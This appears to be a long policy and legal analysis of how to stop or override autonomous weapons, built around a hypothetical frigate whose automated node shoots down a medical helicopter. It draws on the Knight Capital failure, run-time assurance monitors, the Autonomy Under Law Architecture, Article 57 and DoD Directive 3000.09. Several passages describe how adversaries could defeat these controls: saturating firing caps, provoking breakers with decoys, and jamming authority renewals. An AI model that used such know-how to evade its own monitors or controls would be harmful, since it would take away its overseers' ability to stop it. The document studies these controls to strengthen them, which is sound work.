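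From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails naming the old program, but it did not mark them as alerts, and nobody acted on these warnings before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have tripped almost at once.

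Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because those servers then began running the old program too. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

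Knight spent most of the "time to stop" in the harm calculation diagnosing the problem. A crew with a misbehaving node would also be tempted to find the cause first, especially if turning the node off leaves the ship exposed. An order written beforehand, such as "if the node fires at anything you can't identify, disconnect it and then investigate", would spare the crew from having to decide during the emergency which to do first.

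### No exchange stands above a battle

Markets have circuit breakers, but CNAS (2018) noted that "battlefields lack these fail-safes." The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes treaties that would require every side's systems to scale back when fighting intensifies too quickly. The article acknowledges that a market's circuit breaker depends on an exchange with authority over all the traders, and that nobody has such authority in combat. Whether rivals could halt an escalation together depends on relations between states.

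Knight is the better parallel for a single node. The controls it lacked were limits that a firm could put on its own machines without relying on an exchange or needing its competitors' consent. A navy can likewise limit its own nodes without its enemy's agreement.

The enemy can still exploit those limits. An attacker has much more to gain from halting a ship's defences than a trader usually has from halting a whole market. An attacker who knows that the cap is four can send four cheap drones ahead of the missiles, and one who knows that unusual firing trips a breaker can use decoys to provoke it. ARI warns that electronic warfare and deceptive inputs can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness.

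Suppose attacks come on average once in 100 hours, and a false alarm shuts the node down for five minutes. If the shutdown is unrelated to any attack, the chance that one begins during it is about 1 in 1,200, which many captains would accept. If the attacker caused the shutdown, an attack during it is almost certain. Exchanges publish the thresholds that trigger trading halts, but a navy can keep its thresholds secret and change them often, which helps until the enemy has seen enough engagements to guess them.

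An attacker can also advance too gradually to trip a battlefield breaker, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that the breaker might favour such an aggressor. The Center suggests finer measures of aggression as a remedy, but these would make the threshold harder to define and agree on.

Markets can also undo some mistakes, whereas shooting down an aircraft is irreversible. Exchanges cancelled many of the share trades made during the flash crash, and Knight lost only money.

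### Jammed and forged orders

An enemy can jam the radio link so that a stop order never arrives, or forge a stop order so that the node stops when its own side never told it to. Cryptographic signatures prevent most forgery, and a counter or time stamp inside the message prevents the enemy from recording a genuine order and sending it again, but these measures don't prevent jamming.

A node's permission to fire can be set to expire unless the control station regularly renews it, so that losing contact has the same effect as an order to stop. This protects bystanders, but it also lets anyone who can jam the signal disarm the node. The designer has to decide how long the node can go without a renewal before it loses permission to fire.

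Suppose the station sends a renewal every second and one message in ten is lost at random. The last column shows the wrong engagements for a node that fires twice a second and is wrong half the time.

| The node stops after | Average time between false stops | Wrong engagements after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| One missed message | 10 seconds | 1 |
| Three in a row | About 18 minutes | 3 |
| Six in a row | About 13 days | 6 |

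These intervals hold only if messages fail independently. Jamming makes them fail together, so in battle the node that waits for six failures would stop much more often than every 13 days. Renewals sent every second must also come from a machine. They show that the link works and that nobody has ordered a stop, but not that a person has reconsidered whether the node should be running. A human renewal every half hour could show that, with caps to limit the damage in between.

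Radio problems matter most for drones and distant launchers. An officer on the frigate could reach its node through a cable or a switch, which jammers can't block.

### A second machine with a simpler plan

For the fastest engagements, the most promising override is a separate machine that checks the first one before it acts, which engineers call *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with an American F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. Its student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. While the pilot was unconscious, a cockpit alarm repeated "altitude, altitude" and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times. A system called Auto GCAS then detected that the jet was about to crash, rolled its wings level and pulled it out of the dive less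 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The design has three parts. A *primary controller*, which may be a person or software too complex to verify, proposes an action. A *monitor* checks whether the action is safe. If it isn't, a simpler *backup controller* takes over or changes the command. The Boeing 777 uses this kind of design, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is complex, and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understood.

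"Safe" has an exact meaning here. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The monitor therefore has to ask whether the backup still has room to work. If a vehicle can slow down at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from a limit, its highest safe speed is

*v* = √(2*ad*)

A drone that can hover, flying at 70 metres per second and able to brake at 10 metres per second squared, needs 245 metres to stop, so a monitor that keeps it inside an authorised area must start braking at least 245 metres before the edge. An aircraft that can't stop in the air needs a different backup. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of flying in a safe circle until somebody decides what to do next.

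The main advantage of a small monitor is that engineers can verify it thoroughly even if they can't verify the software it watches, and they don't have to verify it again each time that software changes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further by replacing advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation. In the paper's simulations, this kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

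Weapons are a harder case because a monitor for the frigate's interceptors would have to act before the launch, while a diving jet can still recover until the last few seconds. Auto GCAS can also calculate a collision with the ground from the jet's position and motion, but no one can calculate from such data whether an aircraft is carrying patients. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mostly guard against collisions and similar physical dangers, and do less to check whether a command serves the wider mission.

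A monitor can still check whether the node has good enough evidence to act. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose out-of-date map makes a blocked aisle look clear. The remedy is to check the evidence first and block the command if the evidence is too old or unreliable. On the frigate, such a monitor would have found that the transponder check had returned no valid result for two days, and it would have blocked automatic fire at a slow track. A computer can do that well within the half second that the node took to fire. This is the only override in the table that could have saved the helicopter after the node had classified it.

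This works only if the monitor doesn't miss the same errors as the node. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous error in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same error once in a thousand. If all three read the same dead transponder feed, they miss it together, and the second and third checks add nothing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly notes that duplicate copies of learned software tend to share design faults. A different kind of sensor or algorithm gives better protection than another copy. The frigate's monitor would have needed its own receiver, or at least its own record of when the check had last worked.

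### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A warehouse robot can stop when in doubt, but shutting down isn't a safe default for a ship under missile attack. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in high-risk work, distinguishes between holding in a safe state, asking a person and ending the action. It would also require people to establish beforehand who is responsible for the fallback, how long the reviewer has to respond and how many cases are in the reviewer's queue.

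On the frigate, the fallback could be the narrower rule the captain might have chosen from the start, under which the node fires automatically on fast tracks but needs an officer's approval to fire on slow ones. The node would switch to this rule whenever the monitor found a fault in identification. This default is safer than either "keep firing" or "cease fire" because it withdraws the node's authority only where a person can take over.

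The designer must also decide how the node regains full authority. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *latched* systems, which stay with the backup until they meet a release condition, from *unlatched* ones, which return to normal once the danger passes. A latched node could require an officer to examine the fault before automatic fire resumes. That is sensible in quiet waters, but in battle it prolongs the advantage an enemy gains by triggering the backup. An unlatched node recovers by itself but may switch between modes faster than the crew can follow, and Patriot operators in Iraq lost track of a single mode change.

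A captain will also want a switch that turns the monitor off, because a false alarm could otherwise lead to the loss of the ship. But after several false alarms, the captain may turn the monitor off and forget to turn it back on. A sensible compromise would be to have the monitor restart by itself after a few minutes, so that leaving it off takes repeated decisions.

The choice is much easier for a strike on the enemy's launcher, because the ship doesn't need that strike to survive the missile already in the air. The node can hold fire if the case for striking is uncertain.

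### Testing the override

Nobody can know whether an untested override will work. If a stop mechanism works in every one of *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less often than 3 times in *n*. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, they need 3,000 trials without a failure. A computer can run that many in an afternoon for a counter that blocks the fifth engagement, but no navy could stage 3,000 realistic trials of an override that relies on a tired officer and a radio link under enemy jamming.

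Testing cannot confirm that a failure is extremely rare. Civil aviation's standard for catastrophic faults is about one per billion flight hours, and the three billion hours of testing needed to confirm that rate would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years. Engineers have to rely on proof instead, which is practical only for simple devices. This is a strong reason to keep caps, clocks and monitors separate from the complex software they restrain.

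Tests also go out of date. Knight's counter worked until someone moved it, and the frigate's transponder check worked until the update. Crews should therefore repeat the tests after every software change, including ones that seem unrelated to the override.

A drill can cause harm if its test data stays in use afterwards. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday one of its trading desks kept using the test data. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could make similar errors, and a much larger loss followed ten months later. A ship that practises with simulated missiles also needs a careful way to remove them from the screen afterwards.

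### Building legal limits into the machine

Some proposals would build limits into the machine itself to stop it from carrying out unlawful attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of an "active shield", a weapon built so that it can fire only in response to an enemy's aggression. It also mentions the *ethical governor*, software that would check a weapon's actions against international humanitarian law, and notes that several technical problems remain unsolved. One is recognising aggression. The frigate's node was already meant to fire only at attackers, but it misidentified the helicopter as one, and an active shield would have to rely on the same sensors.

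The most elaborate recent proposal is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026 and intended for all AI agents, in business and government as well as defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes first registering each AI system as a legal object that belongs to an identified person or organisation. The orders that govern the system, such as rules of engagement or a mission plan, would pair ordinary text with clauses that a computer can apply. A component called the *legal interlock* would test every proposed act against those clauses before it happened, and could allow the act, deny it, forward it for a decision elsewhere or escalate it to a named person.

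This design combines several kinds of override. An officer could revoke the system's authority, which would also cancel the authority of any subordinate agents it had created. In a drone, a dedicated chip would apply the clauses and enforce a revocation with a physical stop. If the drone lost contact, its authority would lapse at limits on area, duration and types of target set before launch. Some classes of attack would require permission through both a commander's and a legal officer's interlocks, so that one compromised part could not authorise force.

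The architecture would also record when legal authority ended and when the machine stopped, so a force would at least learn from its own records how long its stop takes. Multiplying that delay by the firing rate and the share of firings that are wrong gives the number of unauthorised mistakes.

Another rule is worth copying even for forces that reject the rest. A learning component could use officers' approvals and rejections to narrow the system's authority, but never to widen it. A mistake in that component could leave a ship less well defended, but it could not create a new permission to attack.

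Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the limits. The instruments are only as good as their drafting, and the interlock does not restrain anything the drafter forgot. The commander and the legal officer still have to judge distinction and proportionality. When the chip is out of contact, it applies the orders as they stood at the last update. A paper on weapons is still to come, as are the simulations meant to measure how much the layers of safeguards help. The system is so far only a design, and its defence example is a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone.

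On the frigate, an interlock that applied only the captain's rule would have allowed the shot, because the helicopter met every condition. The record of who approved what would have helped an inquiry, but it would not have protected the patients. The architecture's best chance to prevent the shot would have come two days earlier, when the technical officer installed the software update. The architecture ties a weapon's legal review to the software version the reviewers examined, and a later change can lead to revocation or narrower authority. If the frigate's instruments had required a fresh review after any update, the node would have lost its automatic mode at installation. But the naval office had certified the update, and if the drafters had accepted that certificate as enough, the interlock would have treated the change as authorised and let the node keep firing.

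## Does the law of war let judgement be exercised before the engagement?

Under the law of war, people should judge an attack before it begins, so deciding in advance is not unlawful in itself. Lawyers disagree about how far in advance a person can judge, and about whether a judgement on a class of targets covers the particular object a node later hits. Much of the argument is about Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which lists the precautions attackers must take.

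### Who has to take precautions?

Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify a target, which includes checking that it has no special protection, as a medical aircraft does. When they can choose between targets that offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

The governments negotiating the treaty argued about who these people are, as Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Britain's military manual now applies them to anyone with some discretion over how to carry out the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier. By that test, the captain of the invented frigate and the task group's air-defence commander both had these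 duties. The technical officer who installed the faulty update probably did not, despite being better placed than the captain to find the fault.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The drafters considered requiring attackers to "ensure" they had identified the target correctly, but rejected this as unrealistic. An attacker who takes every feasible precaution and still hits the wrong aircraft has therefore not broken this rule.

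States also differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France requires reasonable certainty. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, whom Sari cites, argue that the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. This approach suits a warship, whose captain could fire at a probable supersonic missile on weaker evidence than at a slow aircraft, which leaves time to check.

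### To whom can anything become apparent in half a second?

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack begins when it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, but the treaty does not specify to whom this must be apparent. On the frigate, no person could have learned anything and acted on it in the half second before launch, or recalled the interceptor afterwards.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon or method. Otherwise, because the law requires only feasible precautions, attackers could reduce their duties by choosing faster weapons. If a weapon fires too fast for anyone to intervene and a slower method would work, the attacker may have to use the slower one.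 A ship facing a supersonic missile has no slower method available, but the frigate had nearly three minutes to deal with a slow track.

A machine could also detect the problem. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer whose work Sari discusses, reads Article 57 as "agnostic" about whether a human or something else takes the precautions. If a separate monitor had detected that the transponder check was not working and blocked the launch, it would have carried out the captain's duty. That duty exists to stop unlawful attacks, and the monitor would have stopped one, even though a computer does not find things apparent as an officer does.

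The answer also depends on when the attack began. People had 72 minutes in which they might have discovered the fault if it began when the watch officer switched the node to automatic at 14:00, but half a second if it began when the node classified the helicopter.

### One attack or many?

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down a missile therefore counts as an attack, but the definition does not settle when an attack starts or how much it includes. If the frigate's node uses all eight interceptors during its two hours, firing two at each of four tracks, the definition leaves open whether that is one attack or several.

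| What counts as one attack | Attacks in the two hours | When someone must judge proportionality | How long the judgement must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 8 | Before each launch | Until that interceptor arrives |
| Each engagement, starting when the node selects a target | 4 | Between selection and launch | Half a second, plus the flight |
| Each engagement, starting at activation | 4 | At 14:00, for every strike the node might make | Until the strike, perhaps two hours later |
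| Engagements close together in time and place | 1 to 4 | Before each group | Until the group ends |
| Each activation | 1 | At 14:00, for the whole period | Two hours |

The ICRC takes the third position. It treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, but holds that each attack starts when a person activates the weapon. It points to the treaty rules on mines, under which several duties that normally apply to attacks begin when someone lays the mine.

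Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, argues that the definitions of an attack at both extremes of the table are wrong. If every shot is an attack and a commander must judge each attack, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, while treating each activation as one attack could let a single judgement cover a great deal of killing. Kwik would group engagements by how close they are in time and space. In an example from the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024), a commander's weapon fires seven shots at the four tanks of a platoon at noon, then six at four tanks guarding the main roads into a city at three o'clock. Kwik counts five attacks across the thirteen shots and eight targets, presumably because the platoon's tanks were together and the others were on separate roads.

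The grouping matters because a proportionality judgement weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Suppose the frigate's four tracks are drones, and the wreckage of the last would fall on a ferry with twelve people aboard. If that drone is an unarmed scout, twelve deaths may well be excessive. The same deaths might look acceptable when weighed against the value of stopping all four drones, even though the first three could be destroyed without causing them.

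Britain, France, Germany and several other states hold that the advantage to be weighed is that of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as several on radars in one air-defence system, but insists that the whole must have definite limits. That seems right. Shooting down four drones in a single raid would count as one attack, but shooting down four that arrive separately over two hours would not, even if the same node did it. The advocacy group Article 36 (2015), named after the Protocol's rule on weapons reviews, warned that increasing autonomy could broaden what counts as an attack until people no longer controlled what happened within it.

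### How long does an advance judgement last?

No rule specifies how many minutes before an engagement a judgement can be made. According to Sari, Britain's manual requires commanders to keep reviewing target lists as circumstances change, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals are explicit that an approved list does not by itself fulfil the duty to verify. The ICRC requires whoever activates a weapon to allow for every reasonably foreseeable change that could occur before the last possible strike. An earlier judgement therefore stays valid as long as those foreseeable changes would not make it wrong.

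How long an advance judgement stays valid depends largely on the kind of target. Missiles, tanks and warships are military objectives *by nature*, and a missile will still be one two hours later. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian truck that soldiers borrow to reach the front is a target only while they are using it, so a judgement about it may no longer hold once they get out.

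Civilian traffic limits the period too. If civilians whom the node can't distinguish from targets arrive at random *r* times an hour on average, and the commander will accept a chance *p* of meeting at least one, the longest period between fresh judgements is

*T* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *r*

In the frigate's strait, protected flights pass once every four hours on average. With the transponder check broken, a captain who would accept a 5 percent chance of one passing must look again after 12 minutes. In mid-ocean, with one such flight every 100 hours, the same captain could wait about five hours. The formula can't replace the legal judgement, because the law sets no percentage and one flight might carry two people or two hundred. But it suggests that two hours was far too long for that strait unless the check worked.

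### Can a judgement cover a target nobody has seen?

The ICRC starts from the premise that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects its targets without human involvement, so people must finish their legal assessment before they activate it. They don't know which object will trigger a strike, so they must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the weapon's area of operation and at any time while it is active.

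Sari's objection to this is the best one: the duty is to verify the particular object under attack, and at activation there is no particular object yet. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a target, and confirming that it is the object the weapon is about to hit. An officer can decide in advance that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, but only the weapon can confirm that the object it has detected is one. If the law required people to make every legal assessment, no autonomous weapon could comply. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari concludes that a machine may complete the check if it can do so well enough, but that, other things being equal, people must do it themselves where that is feasible and more reliable.

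The ICRC could answer that a commander who makes sure only lawful targets can trigger the weapon has, in effect, verified each of them. That is convincing for rockets fired at a tank, but much less so when the objects are varied. Sari's examples show why the machine's share of the work can be easy or hard. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles an area looking for radars, recognises a target by the transmission that makes it a target, and breaks off if the transmission stops. A guided bomb that recognises vehicles from learned visual features relies on proxies for the legally relevant facts. The frigate's node had weaker evidence than either, because it inferred hostility partly from a missing reply.

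Proportionality is harder to delegate. By Sari's reasoning, the rule applies only once the weapon has selected a target, because nobody can weigh the harm before knowing what the weapon will hit and what is nearby. The weapon must then send its sensor data to a person, make the judgement itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians may be at risk. The first option is slow, and Sari thinks current systems cannot do the second. The third makes the weapon much less useful, and would leave a ship undefended whenever a fishing boat was in the way.

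The United States does not think a weapon has to make legal judgements. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) holds that a machine need not be programmed to assess, for example, whether a target is a military objective. Commanders judge whether using the weapon in the circumstances is lawful, and the weapon has to perform as they expect. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists attacking specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon as one use of autonomy. Phalanx works this way. But if the machine does not assess the target and the commander never sees it, nobody assesses it, as happened with the helicopter. The American position is sound only where the commander can foresee nearly everything that might trigger the weapon.

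Tim McFarland, another scholar whom Sari discusses, finds no explicit requirement that a person, rather than software, complete any step of targeting. Boothby agrees, but doubts that weapons making their own attack decisions could obey the rules in the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians. Both infer a lot from the Protocol's silence, though its drafters in 1977 had no such software to rule out. Damian Copeland adds that some of the Protocol's words, such as "doubt", seem to describe a human mind. Sari replies that software meets the rule on doubt if it holds fire below a set level of confidence. That answers the point about doubt, but weighing lives against military advantage is a different task from passing a threshold. People also remain bound by a duty when they let software perform it. Under the draft that the UN's expert group on these weapons was negotiating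 (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the law binds states, warring parties and individuals, "not machines".

Michael Schmitt is the best-known defender of the view that existing law can cope with autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, apply the ordinary rules on attacks to them. Schmitt holds that those who deploy such a weapon remain responsible for what it does, including for the precautions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects that when a drone flies through jamming without a radio link, nobody can establish what it saw, even afterwards. This objection concerns proof more than duty, but a duty is easy to neglect when nobody can check it. The objection has less force on a warship, which keeps its own records.

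### Would machines obey the law better than people?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, while real soldiers are frightened, angry, tired and prone to well-documented errors of judgement. On Heller's account, the machine makes no decisions and only carries out targeting rules that people gave it. Heller adds that telling combatants from civilians often depends on outward signs such as a uniform, so a weapon need not work out what an enemy is thinking. Heller expects machines to comply with the law better than people in time. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Heller argues that a state able to reduce civilian casualties with an autonomous weapon would then have to use it.

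This argument is right that a navy would struggle to justify leaving its officers in charge if it had good evidence that its automatic mode shot down fewer airliners than they did. But evidence that people do a task badly does not show that a particular machine does it well. In the 1988 shoot-down, Aegis had the airliner's altitude right when the crew of the *Vincennes* had it wrong, but in 2003 the Patriot's computer gave its crew false information. A single software fault can also repeat across a fleet, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes on average might still cause a worse disaster than the officers would.

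Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", in which people establish beforehand that a weapon can comply with the law of war. The frigate's update had been certified, but the tests covered only missiles, so the certification gave no assurance about helicopters.

### Missiles at sea, rockets over cities, and people

Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians, according to the ICRC. The law of war is easiest to satisfy in these cases. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) adds that an operator can probably understand what might trigger older defensive systems, because they look for something simple, a projectile in the sky. Shooting down a sea-skimming missile over open water poses almost no risk to civilians, apart from the risk of mistaking something else for the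 missile.

A rocket heading for a city is just as clearly a lawful target, but intercepting it can endanger airliners above the city and people below, where the wreckage falls. Proportionality need not be difficult to judge if the rocket would otherwise land in a crowded street, since the interception should reduce the harm. It is harder to judge when the rocket is heading for a barracks and the wreckage would fall on a suburb. The ICRC wants a new treaty to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Read literally, this rule would forbid automatic rocket defences over cities, where they protect the most civilians. An exception for shooting down incoming weapons would remove the problem.

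Attacks on fixed objects among civilians are riskier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen a category of target and had no radio link for suspending the attack.

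People are the hardest targets to judge in advance, because a lawful target can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. There is also no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that some states treat a white flag as surrender and others only as a wish to talk. The uniform that Heller discusses identifies an enemy soldier, but does not show whether that soldier is giving up. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an attack near Bakhmut in 2024 in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". An operator who expects that result has made no provision for anyone who surrenders. The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC (2026) adds that police might also come to use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last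 resort.

### Operations that injure no one

The rules on verification and proportionality apply to attacks, which are acts of violence. Feeding a missile's seeker false echoes is not violent, so no officer has to judge the proportionality of each pulse. But the duty of constant care covers all military operations, including jamming, so a crew that jams satellite navigation has to consider the risk to nearby airliners. The classification is less clear when a deception draws a missile away from a frigate and towards a ferry, since the enemy launched the missile but the frigate redirected it. Constant care should at least lead the crew to draw the missile out to sea if they can.

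The boundary is uncertain in cyber operations too. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by a group of legal experts, treats a cyber operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. Cutting the power to an intensive-care ward meets that test, but dropping hostile packets at one's own firewall does not. It is less clear whether deleting civilian data or disabling a computer without breaking it counts as an attack. States still lack a common view, and CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that the Red Cross urged them in July 2026 to reach one.

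A commander can approve some automated defences in advance more safely than others. Software that blocks traffic on its own network can run at full speed with little legal risk. If it also strikes back at the machine an intrusion came from, it may disable a hospital computer that the attacker had hijacked, without anyone having checked what the machine was.

### Does a software update need a new legal review?

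Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use and must be able to predict what it will do, which is difficult with software trained on data. The ICRC thinks that a weapon whose effects its users cannot understand or predict is indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful everywhere.

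The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again after a modification that alters how it works or what effects it has. For an autonomous weapon, that includes any change to how it selects or engages targets. By that standard, the frigate's update required a new review because it removed the check that protected civil aircraft.

But nobody knew that. The release note didn't mention transponders, so an official who read it to decide whether the law required a new review could reasonably have decided against one. A navy can't hold a full legal review for every patch, but it can rerun a fixed set of identification tests, including tests on medical flights, and send the software back to the lawyers if any result changes. The review would then depend on the test results rather than on what the programmers believed they had altered. Article 36 binds the state, so the technical officer's failure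 to repeat the tests would not excuse a navy that had no such procedure.

### The captain's decision and the node's

When the captain approved the rule at 13:40, missiles and attack drones were lawful targets and would remain so until 16:00. The captain also relied on a certified check that seemed to protect everyone else. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it recorded its understanding that lawyers should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. On that basis, not knowing about the fault would be a fair defence.

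The rule itself is harder to defend. It let the node fire at slow tracks without approval, even though approval was feasible until many drones arrived at once. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. The ship had officers, radios and time to use them, but the rule did not require the crew to do so. The ICRC's test is stricter, because it obliges the user to consider malfunctions as well as normal operation. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the captain breached Article 57 even without knowing about the update, though a breach is not necessarily a crime.

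The designers made matters worse by treating a missing check as a missing code. The Protocol requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that objects that normally serve civilian purposes are civilian, and the program did the opposite.

Proportionality did not apply at 15:12, because the rule weighs harm from attacks on military objectives and the helicopter was not one. In Sari's view, the node was performing the last part of a legal duty and performed it badly. In the ICRC's view, the node was only equipment, and the captain's assessment at activation had failed to cover a strike that the node's rule allowed. On either view, no person breached a duty during the half second, because nobody aboard could have acted in that time. An inquiry would have to examine the tests that nobody repeated and the decision to leave slow aircraft to the node.

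## What human control do military policies and treaty talks require?

The law of war does not specify how much a person must do while an automated weapon is running. Governments have tried to specify this in orders to their own forces and in United Nations talks in Geneva. Most of the resulting texts call for some form of human judgement, but very little in them requires that a person be able to stop each engagement.

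### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The most detailed public policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which requires that autonomous weapons let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve or watch each engagement. A captain who approves a rule in advance is exercising judgment over the use of force, so a node that leaves no time for a veto can meet this standard.

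The directive's more specific rules require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. It must also give operators clear feedback on its condition. After a weapon enters service, testers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and must look for any new behaviors.

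If the hypothetical frigate were American, its node would have met the limits on time and area, since it fired inside its sector and within its two hours. It would have failed the other requirements. The node reported a broken transponder check as a missing code, which misled the crew, and nobody tested whether the protection for civil aircraft still worked after the update. The Pentagon calls the result an *unintended engagement*, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The rule about retesting software would have done more to protect the helicopter's patients than the requirement for human judgment.

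The directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not the lowest possible level, while keeping the weapon effective. The definition expressly rules out achieving safety by never firing. That is reasonable for a ship's defences, but the directive gives no number for the acceptable level, so officials have to choose it.

### Can anyone supervise a node that leaves no veto window?

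The directive does not require senior review for weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which give a supervisor the least time to intervene. Yet this exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense defines these as weapons whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed.

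Whether a node without a veto window fits that definition depends on how bad its first mistake could be. Suppose a node fires once every 30 seconds and its crew needs ten seconds to stop it. The crew can prevent a second wrong engagement but not the first. A first mistake by the Trophy system on a tank might waste a charge or injure a nearby soldier, but one by a warship beside an air route might destroy an airliner, which hardly anyone would call an acceptable level of damage. A strict reading of the definition would therefore exclude many of the ship defences that the exemption seems meant to cover. The Pentagon could instead read it as covering any weapon that operators can switch off before a series of mistakes grows too long. That reading keeps the exemption usable, but it treats a weapon as supervised even if its operators cannot prevent the first mistake.

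The directive's glossary does not define "time-critical" either. A supersonic missile crossing the horizon clearly qualifies, but a single drone that needs nearly three minutes to arrive may not, unless many others come with it. Senior commanders must not let their forces use an exempt weapon for non-exempt purposes without specific approval. On a strict reading, the frigate's captain would therefore have needed approval before letting the node fire at lone, slow tracks, and it would have been sensible to require it there.

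An exemption removes only the senior review, so the weapon still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review. For non-exempt weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

### Jamming and cyberspace

The directive covers jamming, one of the kinds of engagement in which microseconds matter most, because it applies to non-kinetic as well as kinetic force. But it exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Designers of an automatic jammer must still allow for appropriate human judgment, which in practice means judgment about when and where to turn it on.

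The directive, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover autonomous cyberspace capabilities. This exclusion matters little for packet filters, but a good deal for software that strikes back at the computer an intrusion came from. The law of war still governs such a strike if it amounts to an attack. Lack of time is a poor justification for the exclusion, because a defender who has blocked the hostile traffic usually has time to think before retaliating.

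### The order to rewrite the directive

The 2023 text may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It could have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine it revised in April, but the 2023 text remains the latest public standard.

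The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and must fit the memorandum's policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In the memorandum, "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A node that gives humans no time to veto a shot can meet this definition, because switching it off after a wrong shot is corrective action, and it can also respect the chain of command, because a commander ordered it switched on.

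The White House also wants to stop companies from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The frigate's update would have met only the approval condition, because a government office approved it without knowing what it changed.

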